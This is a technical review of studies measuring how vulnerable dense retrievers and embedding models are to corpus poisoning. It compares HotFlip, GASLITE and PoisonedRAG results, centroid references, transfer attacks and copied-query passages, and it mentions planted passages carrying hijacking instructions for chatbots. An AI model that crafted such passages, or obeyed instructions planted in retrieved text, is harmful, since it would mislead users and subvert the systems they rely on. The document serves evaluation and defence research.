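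Some results are far below those published in 2023. Zhong and colleagues reported 98.6% for Contriever with 50 passages on MS MARCO. In the broad test by Ben-Tov and Sharif, the same attack on the same model reached 4.4% with twice as many passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted 10 results instead of 20, used text instead of tokens, required a message and limited the time. No experiment separates the effects of these four changes.

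A later comparison, *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), controls computing effort more strictly by giving every search method the same amount of computation on a given model. It tests 14 methods on the same eight subjects with four embedding models, including E5 and MiniLM. The three top-ranked methods are all known from work on making chatbots ignore their safety training, and two of them finished in the top three on every model. So a method that is strong against one retriever tends to be strong against others. Ben-Tov and Sharif add that most work on corpus poisoning still uses weaker methods by default.

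### Telling a hard target from a failed search

GASLITE's 9.5% on E5 in the broad test has two possible explanations. A hundred passages may be too few to cover such varied queries on E5, wherever they are placed. Or a hundred may be enough, but GASLITE's search, despite being a strong attack, didn't find text that puts them in the right places.

Ben-Tov and Sharif separate the two with a simulation, the *centroid reference*. They group the attacker's sample queries with k-means as usual, but then insert each group's average vector directly into the index as if it belonged to a passage. They run the held-out queries and count successes in the normal way. A real attacker couldn't do this, because they have to submit text, but the simulation shows what GASLITE would achieve if every search ended exactly at its target.

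These are the broad-test figures for 100 passages on MS MARCO:

| Retriever | GASLITE's text | Centroid vectors | Text as a share of centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 93.6% | 96.1% | 97% |
| Arctic | 18.6% | 81.1% | 23% |
| Contriever-ms | 53.9% | 62.0% | 87% |
| E5 | 9.5% | 47.1% | 20% |
| ANCE | 12.9% | 39.0% | 33% |
| mMPNet | 5.7% | 18.5% | 31% |
| GTR-T5 | 3.4% | 11.5% | 30% |
| MiniLM | 0.9% | 1.3% | 72% |
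| aMPNet | 0.5% | 1.1% | 46% |

MiniLM is a hard target, since even vectors placed exactly on the centroids succeed on only 1.3% of queries. A better search for text could add very little unless it also aimed at points other than the centroids. Against E5, the centroid vectors succeed on almost half of the queries and GASLITE's text achieves only a fifth of that, so E5's low rate is largely due to the limits of the search. A future attack that came closer to the centroids could raise E5's rate several times over, and could conceivably raise Arctic's from 18.6% to 81%, but it would barely change MiniLM's.

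The reference also helps explain the one change in the order of the models. GASLITE does better on ANCE than on E5 in the broad test, but better on E5 in the concept test. With centroid vectors, E5 is again more vulnerable, at 47% against 39% for ANCE. Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the broad test on NQ with four of the models, and there E5 is more vulnerable than ANCE with real text too, at 45% against 41%. The change in order on MS MARCO probably reflects the difficulty of finding good text for E5 more than any special weakness of ANCE.

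In the concept test, GASLITE achieves most of the centroid reference's success on every model. The results therefore depend less on how well the search worked on each model, which is a good technical reason to prefer concept queries for comparing retrievers.

The centroid reference is also limited because there may be no text whose vector lies at a given centroid. A large gap can therefore mean either that the search was poor or that no text can reach the target, and the simulation provides no way to distinguish the two.

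It isn't an upper limit either, since the centroid is not always the best point to aim at. Ben-Tov and Sharif name MiniLM among the models on which a greedy method did slightly better than k-means with small budgets. The gain was only about half a percentage point, but that is large for a model with a rate near 1%.

Scores from dot-product models also depend on the length of the inserted vector, which the centroid doesn't determine. Ben-Tov and Sharif set it to the 99th percentile of the vector lengths of real passages. GASLITE can produce longer vectors, and on Contriever-ms its text did better than the simulation in the concept test. Arctic may rank above Contriever-ms in the centroid column simply because of this choice of length.

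### Which queries a test should use

Ben-Tov and Sharif argue that concept queries come closest to how people manipulate search engines in practice. Someone who spreads lies about a public figure wants to reach people who search for that figure. Someone who plants hidden instructions for an assistant that reads calendars wants the instructions to be retrieved when the user asks about meetings. Both attackers know the subject but can't know how each user will phrase the question. Testing with one known query therefore overstates what they know, while testing with queries on every subject sets a broader goal than most manipulators have.

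They support this with a trial on OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that searches users' documents with MiniLM by default. They loaded the seven Harry Potter novels and inserted the ten passages they had already built for MiniLM from MS MARCO's Potter queries. For 65% of 20 new questions about Harry's character, at least one of these passages appeared in the top three results, compared with 5% for the message alone. MiniLM is one of the most resistant models in the main comparison. However, the novels are a far smaller collection than MS MARCO, and the questions were close in theme to the planted message.

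An attacker can also work without real queries on the subject. When Ben-Tov and Sharif replaced the sample of real queries with about 250 queries per subject written by a language model, the attack sometimes did about as well.

Zhong and colleagues argued for broad queries in 2023. They considered it a stronger demonstration to make passages appear for a wide range of questions the attacker had never seen than to change a passage's rank for one query or a few, as most earlier attacks did. They thought this realistic for open platforms such as Wikipedia, where useless results harm every user. Li and colleagues chose the same design for their 2026 study.

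They also showed that the attacker's sample needn't come from the target population. Fifty passages built for Contriever from NQ questions reached the top 20 for 94.1% of FiQA's investment questions and 69.6% of ArguAna's arguments. Contriever was the easiest model to attack, but Ben-Tov and Sharif found that GASLITE's passages also carried over to other datasets, particularly those on a single topic. They suspect that a varied sample produces passages general enough to cover a narrower subject.

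Li and Lupart (2025) argue in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* that even a broad sample of queries is too much to assume an attacker has. They think an attacker can learn what a corpus contains by searching it and reading the results, but that records of other people's searches are much harder to get. They also worry that an attack fitted to particular queries may work only on those.

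Their attack therefore groups the passages of the corpus instead of the queries. It takes the passage nearest the centre of each group and generates a nonsense text with almost the same vector, in the hope that central passages turn up in many searches. The aim is to fill the results with useless text rather than to promote a message. Li and Lupart tested this method on only one retriever, SimLM, so that experiment can't show which models are more robust.

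The two groups make almost opposite assumptions about the attacker. Ben-Tov and Sharif give the attacker sample queries but no access to the corpus, because collections like Wikipedia change constantly, while Li and Lupart give access to the corpus but no queries. Both assumptions are plausible for some systems. Many public collections are easy to download, but a company's internal documents may be closed to an outsider who can still guess what employees ask about.

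An attacker may also know only part of a query. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) tested this on a hybrid retriever with queries from SciFact, a set of scientific claims. An attacker who knew two randomly chosen words of each query and planted five passages succeeded on 51% of the queries. With four words, out of an average of about eight usable ones, the rate was 94%. With the full query, the attack succeeded every time on bge-small, a small embedding model, the same ceiling that Ben-Tov and Sharif reached. A test in which the attacker knows more than the subject but less than the full query could therefore also be informative, provided the testers specify exactly what the attacker knows.

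Labels for these settings aren't always consistent. *Led to Mislead* (2026), a paper on attacks against ranking models, distinguishes attacks that need no queries, attacks on groups of related queries and attacks on single queries. It puts HotFlip attacks with clustered queries in the middle group. But those attacks use clusters only to divide the queries among several passages. The test queries in the 2023 comparison covered all of NQ, a much harder target than a single topic.

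Concept queries are the strongest candidate among Ben-Tov and Sharif's three designs for comparing models. They match a common attacker motive, they separate most of the models, and GASLITE comes close to its objective on them. The broad test is still needed for models as weak as Contriever, and for attackers who want to spoil a whole search engine. The known-query test is best used as a check on the attack. If an attack can't reach the top 10 for a query it was built for, its low success rates in harder tests are poor evidence that a model is safe.

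Concept queries also make it possible to test models whose weights are secret. With ten passages on the Potter queries, Ben-Tov and Sharif succeeded on 72% to 76% of held-out queries for both E5 and text-embedding-3-small, an OpenAI model available only as a paid service. The similar rates don't prove that the two models are equally vulnerable. The attack on E5 could use gradients, while the attack on the OpenAI model had to change tokens at random and check whether the similarity improved. A white-box attack on the OpenAI model might have succeeded more often.

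### When the model has already trained on the queries

The query dataset is another variable. Training on a dataset teaches a model to place that dataset's queries close to the passages that answer them, so a planted passage should be harder to rank above those passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose MS MARCO partly because they expected this effect.

The best evidence comes from the two Contriever models, which differ only in extra training on MS MARCO. In the broad test, attack success is 94% without that training and 54% with it. In the concept test, attack success is at the ceiling for both models, so no benefit is visible. It isn't clear whether the extra training would protect the model on queries from outside MS MARCO.

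Comparisons across datasets are harder to interpret. GASLITE did better on NQ than on MS MARCO against all four models that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested on both. For Contriever-ms the broad-test rate was 73% on NQ and 54% on MS MARCO, and for ANCE it was 41% and 13%. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the difference to MS MARCO's queries, which they consider more challenging. MS MARCO's corpus is also more than three times the size of NQ's. Both models were trained on MS MARCO, so familiarity with the data could also have made them harder to attack there.

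Zhong and colleagues (2023) also tested DPR-nq, which was trained on NQ instead of MS MARCO. If models were protected mainly by having trained on the dataset being attacked, DPR-nq should be harder to attack on NQ than on MS MARCO. But with 50 passages, the attack success rate was 18.8% on NQ and 13.9% on MS MARCO. So MS MARCO seems to be harder to attack regardless of which dataset the model trained on.

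Training may still have some effect on top of that. From NQ to MS MARCO, the rate fell by two thirds for ANCE, from 34.3% to 11.6%, but by only a quarter for DPR-nq. Each model was therefore harder to attack than the other on the dataset it was trained on, as the training explanation predicts. However, the models also differ in other ways, and these are single runs.

If the effect is real, a test on NQ would favour DPR-nq over ANCE and a test on MS MARCO would favour ANCE, even if neither model is more robust in general. Testing on MS MARCO largely avoids this problem for the nine retrievers, since eight of them were trained on it. But the rates may be too optimistic for a hospital or a law firm, because none of these models was trained on their documents and questions.

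## Eight retrievers, six built on large language models, under one attack

Most of the retrievers in the earlier tests are small BERT-style networks with about 110 million parameters. The retrievers that now lead search benchmarks are mostly built on large language models and have billions of parameters. In April 2026, Li and colleagues published a comparison that includes six of these larger models. With 50 planted passages, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of HotpotQA's test queries for the model that was easiest to attack and on 0.0% for the hardest. The hardest model may resist poisoning, or the attack's search may have failed to find effective passages for it, and we can't tell which from the success rate alone.

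### The models and the results

The attack is the faster version of HotFlip from the group's 2025 repetition. Li and colleagues built 10 or 50 passages of 50 tokens from each dataset's training queries, one per k-means group and with no message in them. They measured the success rate at 20 on held-out queries and ran every test with five seeds. These are the average success rates with 50 passages, in percent:

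| Retriever | Exact model | Parameters | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-ms | contriever-msmarco | 110 million | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | bge-m3 | 561 million | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | Linq-Embed-Mistral | 7 billion | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | reason-embed-qwen3-8b-0928 | 8 billion | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| DIVER | Diver-Retriever-4B | 4 billion | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
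| Qwen3 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 8 billion | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | ReasonIR-8B | 8 billion | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 7 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Li and colleagues call the first model "Contriever", but the file they list is the version with extra training on MS MARCO, known in other tests as Contriever-ms. Its score on ordinary MS MARCO search, 40.7, also matches Contriever-ms and is about twice the original Contriever's. The group's figure for "Contriever" on NQ with ten passages fell from 96.9% in 2025 to 78.8% in 2026, and much of that drop is probably because the two figures come from different models.

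The last six models in the table start from language models that were trained to predict the next word. Most of them process text from left to right and take the passage's vector from the last token, the only one that has the whole text before it. They are also designed to take a short instruction before each query that describes the search task. Three of the six (ReasonIR, DIVER and ReasonEmbed) were further trained on questions that take some reasoning to match with an answer. This training doesn't consistently make models harder to attack. ReasonIR is the second hardest model to attack on every dataset, while DIVER and ReasonEmbed are the two easiest cosine models to attack on MS MARCO.

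### How the order changes between datasets

Results on two of the three datasets support opposite choices between Linq and DIVER. The attack succeeds three times as often on Linq as on DIVER on HotpotQA, but twelve times as often on DIVER as on Linq on MS MARCO. Variation between seeds can't explain this reversal, since every standard deviation in the table is below 2 points.

The comparison also depends on the budget. On NQ with ten passages, DIVER is easier to attack than BGE-M3, at 10.6% against 6.3%, but with 50 passages the two are level. On HotpotQA, Qwen3's rate is only 0.8% with ten passages but rises to 11.0% with 50.

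Only the most and least vulnerable models keep their places across all datasets and both budgets. Contriever-ms is always the easiest target, and no model has a lower rate than GTE. Linq, Qwen3 and ReasonIR also have rates that round to 0.0% on MS MARCO with ten passages, but Linq reaches 43.8% on HotpotQA with 50. A zero on one dataset at one budget is therefore poor evidence of safety, though GTE's six zeros are much harder to dismiss.

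### Two explanations for GTE's zeros

The rates are rounded to one decimal place, so 0.0% on MS MARCO means the attack succeeded on fewer than four of the 6,980 queries in an average run. Li and colleagues call this perfect resistance. They recommend GTE and ReasonIR to anyone mainly worried about an attacker with access to the model's weights.

Their reading has some support. The same procedure worked on Linq, which is about the same size as GTE. GTE also has the best ordinary search score on MS MARCO of all the models they tested, so it isn't a poor search engine that fails in some odd way on all input. It was also the most stable overall when they misspelled or reworded the queries, although that is a different kind of stability. GTE's developers have not published the details of its training, so nobody can point to a cause there.

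The other possibility is that HotFlip got stuck. One search method with fixed settings gives only a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, although Li and colleagues describe their white-box test as an upper bound on how effective an attack can be. A lower bound of zero is consistent with any level of vulnerability.

GTR-T5, an older retriever unrelated to GTE despite the name, also scored 0% when Ben-Tov and Sharif ran the 2023 attack on it with 100 passages and all kinds of MS MARCO queries. It was the only zero among their nine models, so GTR-T5 would have looked the safest under that attack. But GASLITE's success rate on GTR-T5 was more than three times its rate on MiniLM. Although GTR-T5 is a fairly hard target, it scored 0% because the 2023 attack was weak. That attack's passages appeared in the first 100 results for 0.04% of queries, compared with 27% for GASLITE's passages and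 54% for the centroid vectors.

GTE may really be as hard to poison as it looks, or it may only look that way, as GTR-T5 did. The 2026 paper doesn't report how similar the finished passages were to their targets. It also doesn't give the number of search steps or candidate tokens, and refers readers to its code for the details.

### What would settle it

The centroid reference would be the experiment that takes the least work, because it needs no search for text and Li and colleagues already had to group the training queries. If the 50 centroids themselves also failed, 50 passages aimed at them would be too few for GTE, however good the text. If the centroids succeeded on, say, a third of the queries, either the search missed text with vectors near them or no such text exists.

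To help tell these last two cases apart, an evaluator can record the similarity between each passage and its group's average throughout the search. If the similarity stays close to its value for the random starting text, the search has failed. If it rises substantially and levels off at about the same value in every run, GTE looks more like a resistant model.

The raw similarity is hard to interpret without reference points from the same model. *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026) measured how E5 and the small embedding model BGE-base score different texts against scientific claims. A random string had an average cosine similarity of 0.74 on E5 and 0.58 on BGE-base, while the best relevant passage averaged 0.84 and 0.80, respectively. A similarity of 0.75 would be barely above the random string's average on E5, but on BGE-base it would be much closer to the relevant passage's average than to the random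 string's.

The known-query test would show whether HotFlip works on GTE at all. An evaluator could also try a very crude attack by planting 50 passages that each copy one common training question. If even a few of those were retrieved for similar test questions, the copies would have beaten 5,000 steps of gradient search, and the zero would clearly reflect a failure of the search.

A longer attack passage should get more search steps. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that GASLITE got closer to its target as they gave it more tokens, up to about 200. But a longer passage also has more positions to improve. When Gupta doubled the attack text from 256 to 512 characters without adding steps, success on BGE-base fell from 85% to 80%. Giving HotFlip 100 tokens on GTE with the same number of steps could therefore make the attack look weaker.

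### Stronger attacks on newer models

The most direct experiment would be to run GASLITE on the same GTE model. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked a different model that they call GTE, and it was the easiest of their three newer models to poison with concept queries. Theirs is gte-modernbert-base, a small encoder built on ModernBERT, an updated version of BERT. The one with the zeros is gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, which has 7 billion parameters and is built on the language model Qwen2. The two models have little in common besides the name, so neither result contradicts the other.

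The other two newer models in their test, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (the smallest version of Qwen3) and Stella (stella_en_1.5B_v5, based on Qwen2), are built on language models. When GASLITE crafted one passage for a known query, the passage reached the top 10 every time on all three newer models. The table shows how often the passage ranked first, and the average success rate at 10 in the concept test.

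| Retriever | Known query, first place by copying the query | Known query, first place with GASLITE | Concept, 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-ModernBERT | 16% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 98% | 96% | 43.0% |
| Stella | 38% | 96% | 20.3% |

An attacker who knows the query has little need for GASLITE against Qwen3-0.6B. An unrelated toxic statement followed by a copy of the query ranks first 98% of the time, slightly more often than GASLITE's passage.

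Ben-Tov and Sharif say GTE-ModernBERT and Qwen3-0.6B are about as vulnerable as the average of their nine smaller models. That is roughly right if the two Contrievers are left out, since leaving them out lowers the average from 64% to 54%. The attack's success rate also varies a lot by subject. On Qwen3-0.6B, it was 74% for queries about Harry Potter but only 26% for those about iPhones.

They call Stella slightly more robust, which understates the difference. Its rate of 20.3% is lower than that of any of the nine smaller models, the lowest of which is aMPNet's 26.5%. But they designed GASLITE's settings for models a tenth of Stella's size, and they expect that adapting the attack to larger models would raise the rate. They don't report a centroid reference for Stella, so its low rate has the same two possible explanations as GTE's zeros. Stella also provides the closest evidence about GTE,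 because both come from Qwen2. A good attack on Stella always succeeded on known queries and succeeded on a fifth of concept queries, so it would be a little surprising if GTE were completely immune, though the two differ in size and training.

The two studies' success rates aren't directly comparable. Both attacked Contriever-ms with broad queries on MS MARCO. HotFlip, the weaker attack, succeeded on 89.3% of queries with 50 passages, while GASLITE succeeded on 53.9% with 100. The HotFlip figure counts the first 20 results instead of the first 10, but this explains only part of the gap, since GASLITE reached just 79.3% even in the first 100. GASLITE's passages also had to carry a message and survive conversion to text, and Li and colleagues don't mention checking for tokens that change in conversion.

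Newer attacks on such models need less access. *Someone Hid It* (February 2026) presents an attack on language-model retrievers that needs neither the weights nor the target queries. Gupta's attack, from November, needs only similarity scores. It starts with a string of punctuation, changes one random character at a time, and keeps each change that raises the string's similarity to a known query. The string may not contain any of the query's words. After 50,000 attempted changes, an attack counts as successful if the string scores higher than every passage annotators marked as relevant.

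Even this blunt method works on recent models. On the claims in SciFact, it succeeded for 84% of queries on Qwen3-0.6B and 82% on BGE-M3, and the two models were within 4 points on six of the seven datasets. But under HotFlip with 50 passages on HotpotQA, BGE-M3 was more than twice as vulnerable as Qwen3-0.6B, at 55.0% against 25.1%. The datasets and the definition of success differ, so these results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat the HotpotQA gap as a fixed property of the two models.

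### Equal settings are not equal effort

Using the same settings for every model was reasonable in the 2023 comparison, where the five models were similar in size. It is harder to justify for the eight models of 2026, which differ in almost everything that determines how hard the search is.

The Qwen-based models have vocabularies of about 150,000 tokens and BGE-M3 has about 250,000, compared with 30,000 for BERT-style models such as Contriever-ms. If the search shortlists 100 replacements at each step, as the 2025 version does, it tries one token in 300 on Contriever-ms and one in 1,500 on Qwen3. Many of the extra tokens come from languages other than English. The passages that Li and colleagues print for DIVER mix pieces of English with Chinese, Turkish and German, although the queries are all in English.

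A larger vocabulary also gives the attacker more options, so it could help a search that runs long enough. Vocabulary size can't be the whole reason for GTE's zeros, because Qwen2 and Qwen3 have almost the same vocabulary and the attack had some success on Qwen3 and ReasonEmbed.

The computing needed to try one candidate grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so each step on GTE takes around 60 times as much computing as a step on Contriever-ms. If the evaluators equalised computing instead of steps, GTE would get only about 80 steps for Contriever-ms's 5,000, and the attack on GTE would almost certainly fail. Neither rule ensures that the search gets equally close to its target on both models.

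The model embeds each query together with the instruction in front of it, so the instruction's wording shifts the centroids that the attacker aims at. Li and colleagues used each developer's default instruction and didn't count instructions towards the 50 tokens. If a company writes its own instruction, its query vectors will differ somewhat, and passages built for the default may be less effective against them.

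The number of candidates tried is also a poor measure of effort. With its standard settings, GASLITE makes 20 replacements in each of 100 rounds and tries 128 tokens for each replacement, or about 256,000 candidates. HotFlip with 5,000 steps and 100 candidates per step tries 500,000. GASLITE is the stronger attack despite trying about half as many, partly because it averages its gradients. Without that averaging, its success on the Harry Potter queries used to build the attack fell from 85% to 71% on E5.

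Gupta's results show what a fixed number of steps can do to a comparison, even between models of similar size. These are the success rates over five datasets after different numbers of attempted changes:

| Retriever | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 28.8% | 72.4% | 85.4% | 96.6% |
| Contriever | 16.6% | 58.4% | 74.2% | 90.8% |
| BGE-base | 16.2% | 46.5% | 59.1% | 78.3% |

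Contriever and BGE-base appear equally robust after 1,000 changes, but they are 12 points apart after 5,000. The gap between E5 and BGE-base doubles from 13 to 26 points and then narrows to 18, as few queries remain on which the attack against E5 hasn't already succeeded.

The order of the three otherwise stays the same, but changing the allowed characters altered it. With letters, digits and symbols allowed, the attack succeeded on 98% of SciFact queries for E5 and 95% for Contriever. When Gupta removed the letters, the rates fell to 44% for E5 and 57% for Contriever, a much larger drop for E5.

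## Tests that plant the same text for every model

It is hard to build a separate, equally good attack for each model. An evaluator can avoid this problem by writing the adversarial passages once and planting the same ones for every retriever. The only extra computation is embedding a few hundred passages. The test also works on closed models, which companies offer only through an interface that takes text and returns a vector. Anyone with the passages can repeat the test exactly. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses one fixed set of 100 target questions for each type of attack because earlier studies used different questions, which made their results hard to compare.

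A test that plants the same text for every model simulates a weaker attacker than one who knows which model a system uses and can fit the text to it. The test measures only how each model scores that fixed passage.

### Optimised passages seldom work on a second model

The strongest shared text seems to come from a good attack on one of the models. Trying that text unchanged on another model is a *transfer attack*.

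Transfer attacks almost always fail when the passages target broad queries. Zhong and colleagues got success rates below 0.5%, and the 2025 repetition found mostly 0%. In the 2026 comparison of eight retrievers, Li and colleagues found rates below 1% for every pair of different models. If an evaluator planted such passages for every model, whichever model was used to craft them would look very vulnerable and the rest would look safe.

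Passages aimed at a single known query transfer between models much better. Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, put ten optimised tokens in front of a malicious instruction and counted how often the passage reached the first five results in FiQA. They did this for eight models, three of them closed, then tested the passages optimised for each model on the other seven.

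| Retriever under attack | Passages built for this model | Passages built for the other seven (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 81% |
| text-embedding-v4 (Alibaba, closed) | 100% | 81% |
| voyage-3.5-lite (Voyage AI, closed) | 100% | 50% |
| GTE-ModernBERT | 100% | 46% |
| Contriever-ms | 100% | 34% |
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI, closed) | 90% | 20% |

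The figures are coarse, since every rate behind the averages is a multiple of ten and so probably comes from only ten queries. Still, they are far from zero, most likely because the best ten tokens for a single question include words related to it, which other models also represent as related. FiQA is also a small corpus, so a planted passage competes with fewer others.

Even these passages can't serve as neutral text. The direct attack works on all eight models, but the transferred passages make OpenAI's model look more than four times as safe as Qwen3-0.6B. The results also depend on which model the passages were built for. Passages built for Contriever-ms never reached the top five on OpenAI's model, while those built for Voyage AI's model did so 30% of the time. Belonging to the same model family explains only a little of the high success rates on the Qwen models. Chang and colleagues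 note that passages transfer well within the Qwen family, which includes Alibaba's model, but passages built for the four models outside the family also succeeded on the Qwen models 81% of the time.

### A copy of the question

To avoid favouring any model, testers usually take the planted text from the target question. *PoisonedRAG* set the convention of copying each question into five passages. Korn notes in *Architecture Matters* (2026) that a chatbot that reads only five passages may then receive only the attacker's text.

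On Contriever, a plain copy of the question does at least as well as optimised text. Zhang and colleagues score retrieval with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if the retriever returns most of the planted passages and little else. On NQ, the simple version of *PoisonedRAG* and its white-box version, which uses gradients to improve the copied question, both scored 0.96. On MS MARCO, the simple version scored 0.93 and the white-box version 0.84.

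Zhang and colleagues also compared three retrievers and found all of them vulnerable. This is a useful warning, but like the results of other known-query attacks, it helps little in choosing between models.

### What surrounds the copy

Copying the question into a planted passage is much less effective when the rest of the passage is off topic. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested this on five embedding models of the BERT family with MS MARCO queries. They inserted the question one to three times into either a random real passage or a string of scrambled words. In a separate test, they inserted a random sentence into a relevant passage, as an attacker would to attach a message to good content.

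Each planted passage is ranked alone against the whole corpus. The table shows the percentage of planted passages that reached the top five results when the insertion was at the start.

| Retriever | Question once, real passage | Question three times, real passage | Question three times, scrambled words | Random sentence, relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 1.6 | 42.9 | 74.6 | 34.2 |
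| BGE-large | 1.4 | 34.0 | 73.4 | 56.3 |
| Arctic | 4.3 | 42.5 | 63.3 | 56.1 |
| E5, no labelled training | 18.4 | 37.5 | 72.2 | 33.2 |
| E5, labelled training | 0.0 | 46.8 | 53.4 | 66.4 |

E5 with labelled training is the hardest model to fool when a real passage contains one copy of the question, but the easiest when it contains three. It is the hardest again when the three copies are placed among scrambled words. None of these texts comes from a search, so unequal search effort can't explain these changes. The models respond differently to small changes in the text, so an evaluator who used only one of these tests would get a ranking that doesn't hold for the others.

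One of the two E5 models is the other after further training on labelled data, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of that training. It cut the success rate from 18% to zero with a single copied question, but doubled the rate with an inserted sentence. Tamber and Lin suggest that a model without labelled training is more easily affected by surface matches with the query and less easily by text that requires a deeper understanding of relevance. This fits both results, but not the test with three copies in a real passage, where the model without labelled training was safer.

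The text's position also matters. Moving the single copy from the start of a real passage to the end doubled the rate for E5 without labelled training, to 37%, and left the other four models at about 1% or below. Chang and colleagues found an even larger effect on OpenAI's model, where a prefix optimised for the start of the text worked 80% of the time at the start and almost never at position 20. Testing only one layout can therefore make a model look safe when the attack would succeed with another.

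In the inserted-sentence test, the relevant passage is the one that each retriever ranks at the top, so the models don't all get the same text. Tamber and Lin repeated the test with passages that GPT-4o wrote for each question, which are the same for every model. The five models kept their order with passages of about 50 or 100 words, but with 200 words Arctic became the easiest target instead of the E5 model with labelled training.

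The message itself can also change the result. When Tamber and Lin inserted hateful sentences instead of random ones, the rate on BGE-large rose from 56% to 79%, possibly because the sentences differed in length.

The copied question probably does so much better in *PoisonedRAG* partly because of the text that follows it. When Tamber and Lin put the question in front of passages that BGE-large already ranked fifth, 55% of them moved up to first place. A single copy never moved a random passage to first place. *PoisonedRAG*'s made-up texts are on topic, so the copy only has to improve a passage that is already a good match.

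The kind of query also matters. When each passage contained one copy of the query among scrambled words, BGE-large ranked 18% to 19% of the passages in the top five for MS MARCO queries, but 98% for CLIMATE-FEVER and 99.5% for SciFact. The queries in those two datasets are claims rather than questions, and a copied claim may already read like a passage that supports it. SciFact is therefore close to a best case for an attacker who copies queries.

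### Separating the copy from the added text

SciFact is also one of the two datasets in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, the November 2026 study that also tested attackers who know only part of a query. The other is NFCorpus, a medical collection. The study's main contribution is a set of matched controls. Every planted passage contains the full query, followed by one of four things:

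- nothing
- an instruction meant to hijack a chatbot
- harmless filler of the same length
- snippets of the same length from the corpus that share no keywords with the query

If the instruction does more damage than the snippets, the cause must be something about the added text, since the copied query and the length are the same.

The study tests BM25, latent semantic analysis (a technique from 1990 that compresses word counts into short vectors) and a hybrid that merges their rankings. This hybrid contains no neural network, though the term often refers to keyword search combined with a neural embedding model. A smaller check uses BGE-small, a modern embedding model.

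The attack succeeded on every SciFact query for all four systems, with five passages aimed at one query at a time. The planted passages contain the query and the instruction. The table shows ordinary search quality before and after, as nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Clean corpus | Five planted passages | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 61% |
| Latent semantic analysis | 0.295 | 0.119 | 60% |
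| Hybrid | 0.465 | 0.183 | 61% |
| BGE-small | 0.713 | 0.271 | 62% |

Four very different systems lose almost the same share of their nDCG because of how it is calculated. The measure divides the credit for a relevant passage by log₂(rank + 1). If five planted copies take the first five places, a relevant passage that was first drops to sixth, and its credit falls from 1 to 1/log₂ 7, or about 0.36. Relevant passages that were sixth to tenth lose all their credit because they leave the top ten. Five successful copies would therefore cause a fall of roughly 60% in almost any system, so a fall of that size shows that the attack worked but not which system is more robust.

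nDCG@10 is more useful than attack success for comparing different numbers of planted passages. For the hybrid, nDCG@10 fell to 0.328 with one planted passage, 0.232 with three and 0.183 with five, while attack success was 100% in all three cases. Attack success also doesn't show how often relevant passages remain in the results. Even with five planted passages, 55% of queries still had a relevant passage in the top ten.

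The controls show that the copied query causes nearly all of the attack's effect on SciFact, where adding the instruction changed the hybrid's nDCG@10 by just 0.0003. On NFCorpus, the instruction raised the hybrid's nDCG@10 by 0.038 and the corpus snippets raised it by a further 0.037, so each addition made the attack slightly weaker. BM25's score barely changed in any of these comparisons.

The added text thus affects systems that compress a whole passage into one vector, but there is no sign that its malicious meaning does. Any addition moves the vector away from the query, some further than others. The effect is probably larger on NFCorpus because its queries average only about 2.5 distinct content words, compared with 8.3 in SciFact, so the copied query makes up less of the planted passage.

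BGE-small showed the same pattern. On NFCorpus, five planted passages containing only the query cut nDCG@10 from 0.345 to 0.137, while five with the instruction added cut it to 0.205. Attack success fell only from 100% to 98.8%. The study didn't run the harmless controls on BGE-small, so it's unclear whether ordinary text would have weakened the attack as much.

An evaluator also has to decide whether to plant passages for one query at a time or for all queries at once. When the study planted all the passages in NFCorpus at once, latent semantic analysis returned a passage aimed at the query for 81% of queries, but it returned at least one planted passage for 97%. A rate measured on a shared corpus can therefore include passages aimed at other queries.

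### When the question is always in the passage

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, measured how often the passages planted in published tests copy the target question. Their measure, *containment*, is the share of passages that include the question word for word, ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces. Containment was 100% for every attack they found that targets specific questions and whose text has been released.

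Kumar and Sahaym also checked 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight used passages that contained the question, five relied on another giveaway, such as repeated text or an unusual length, two used neither, and six gave too little information to tell. Their main concern is with filters meant to remove planted passages, since a filter can score well on such a test just by recognising the copied question.

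The shortcut also distorts comparisons of retrievers. A search engine should give a high score to a passage that contains the user's exact question, so the test partly penalises models for ranking correctly. It mostly measures word matching, which is what keyword search does best. In the stress test, BM25 returned a planted passage for every SciFact query. A test that used only copied questions would suggest that BM25 has no resistance, although it was the safest system against unknown questions in the 2023 comparison.

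*PoisonedRAG*'s released files contain only the made-up texts, and one line of its code adds the questions when it runs. A researcher who runs the code plants passages that all contain their questions (100% containment), while one who loads the files directly plants passages that don't (0%). Both could truthfully report using *PoisonedRAG*'s passages. If they tested different retrievers, the gap between their results could come from this difference in the passages.

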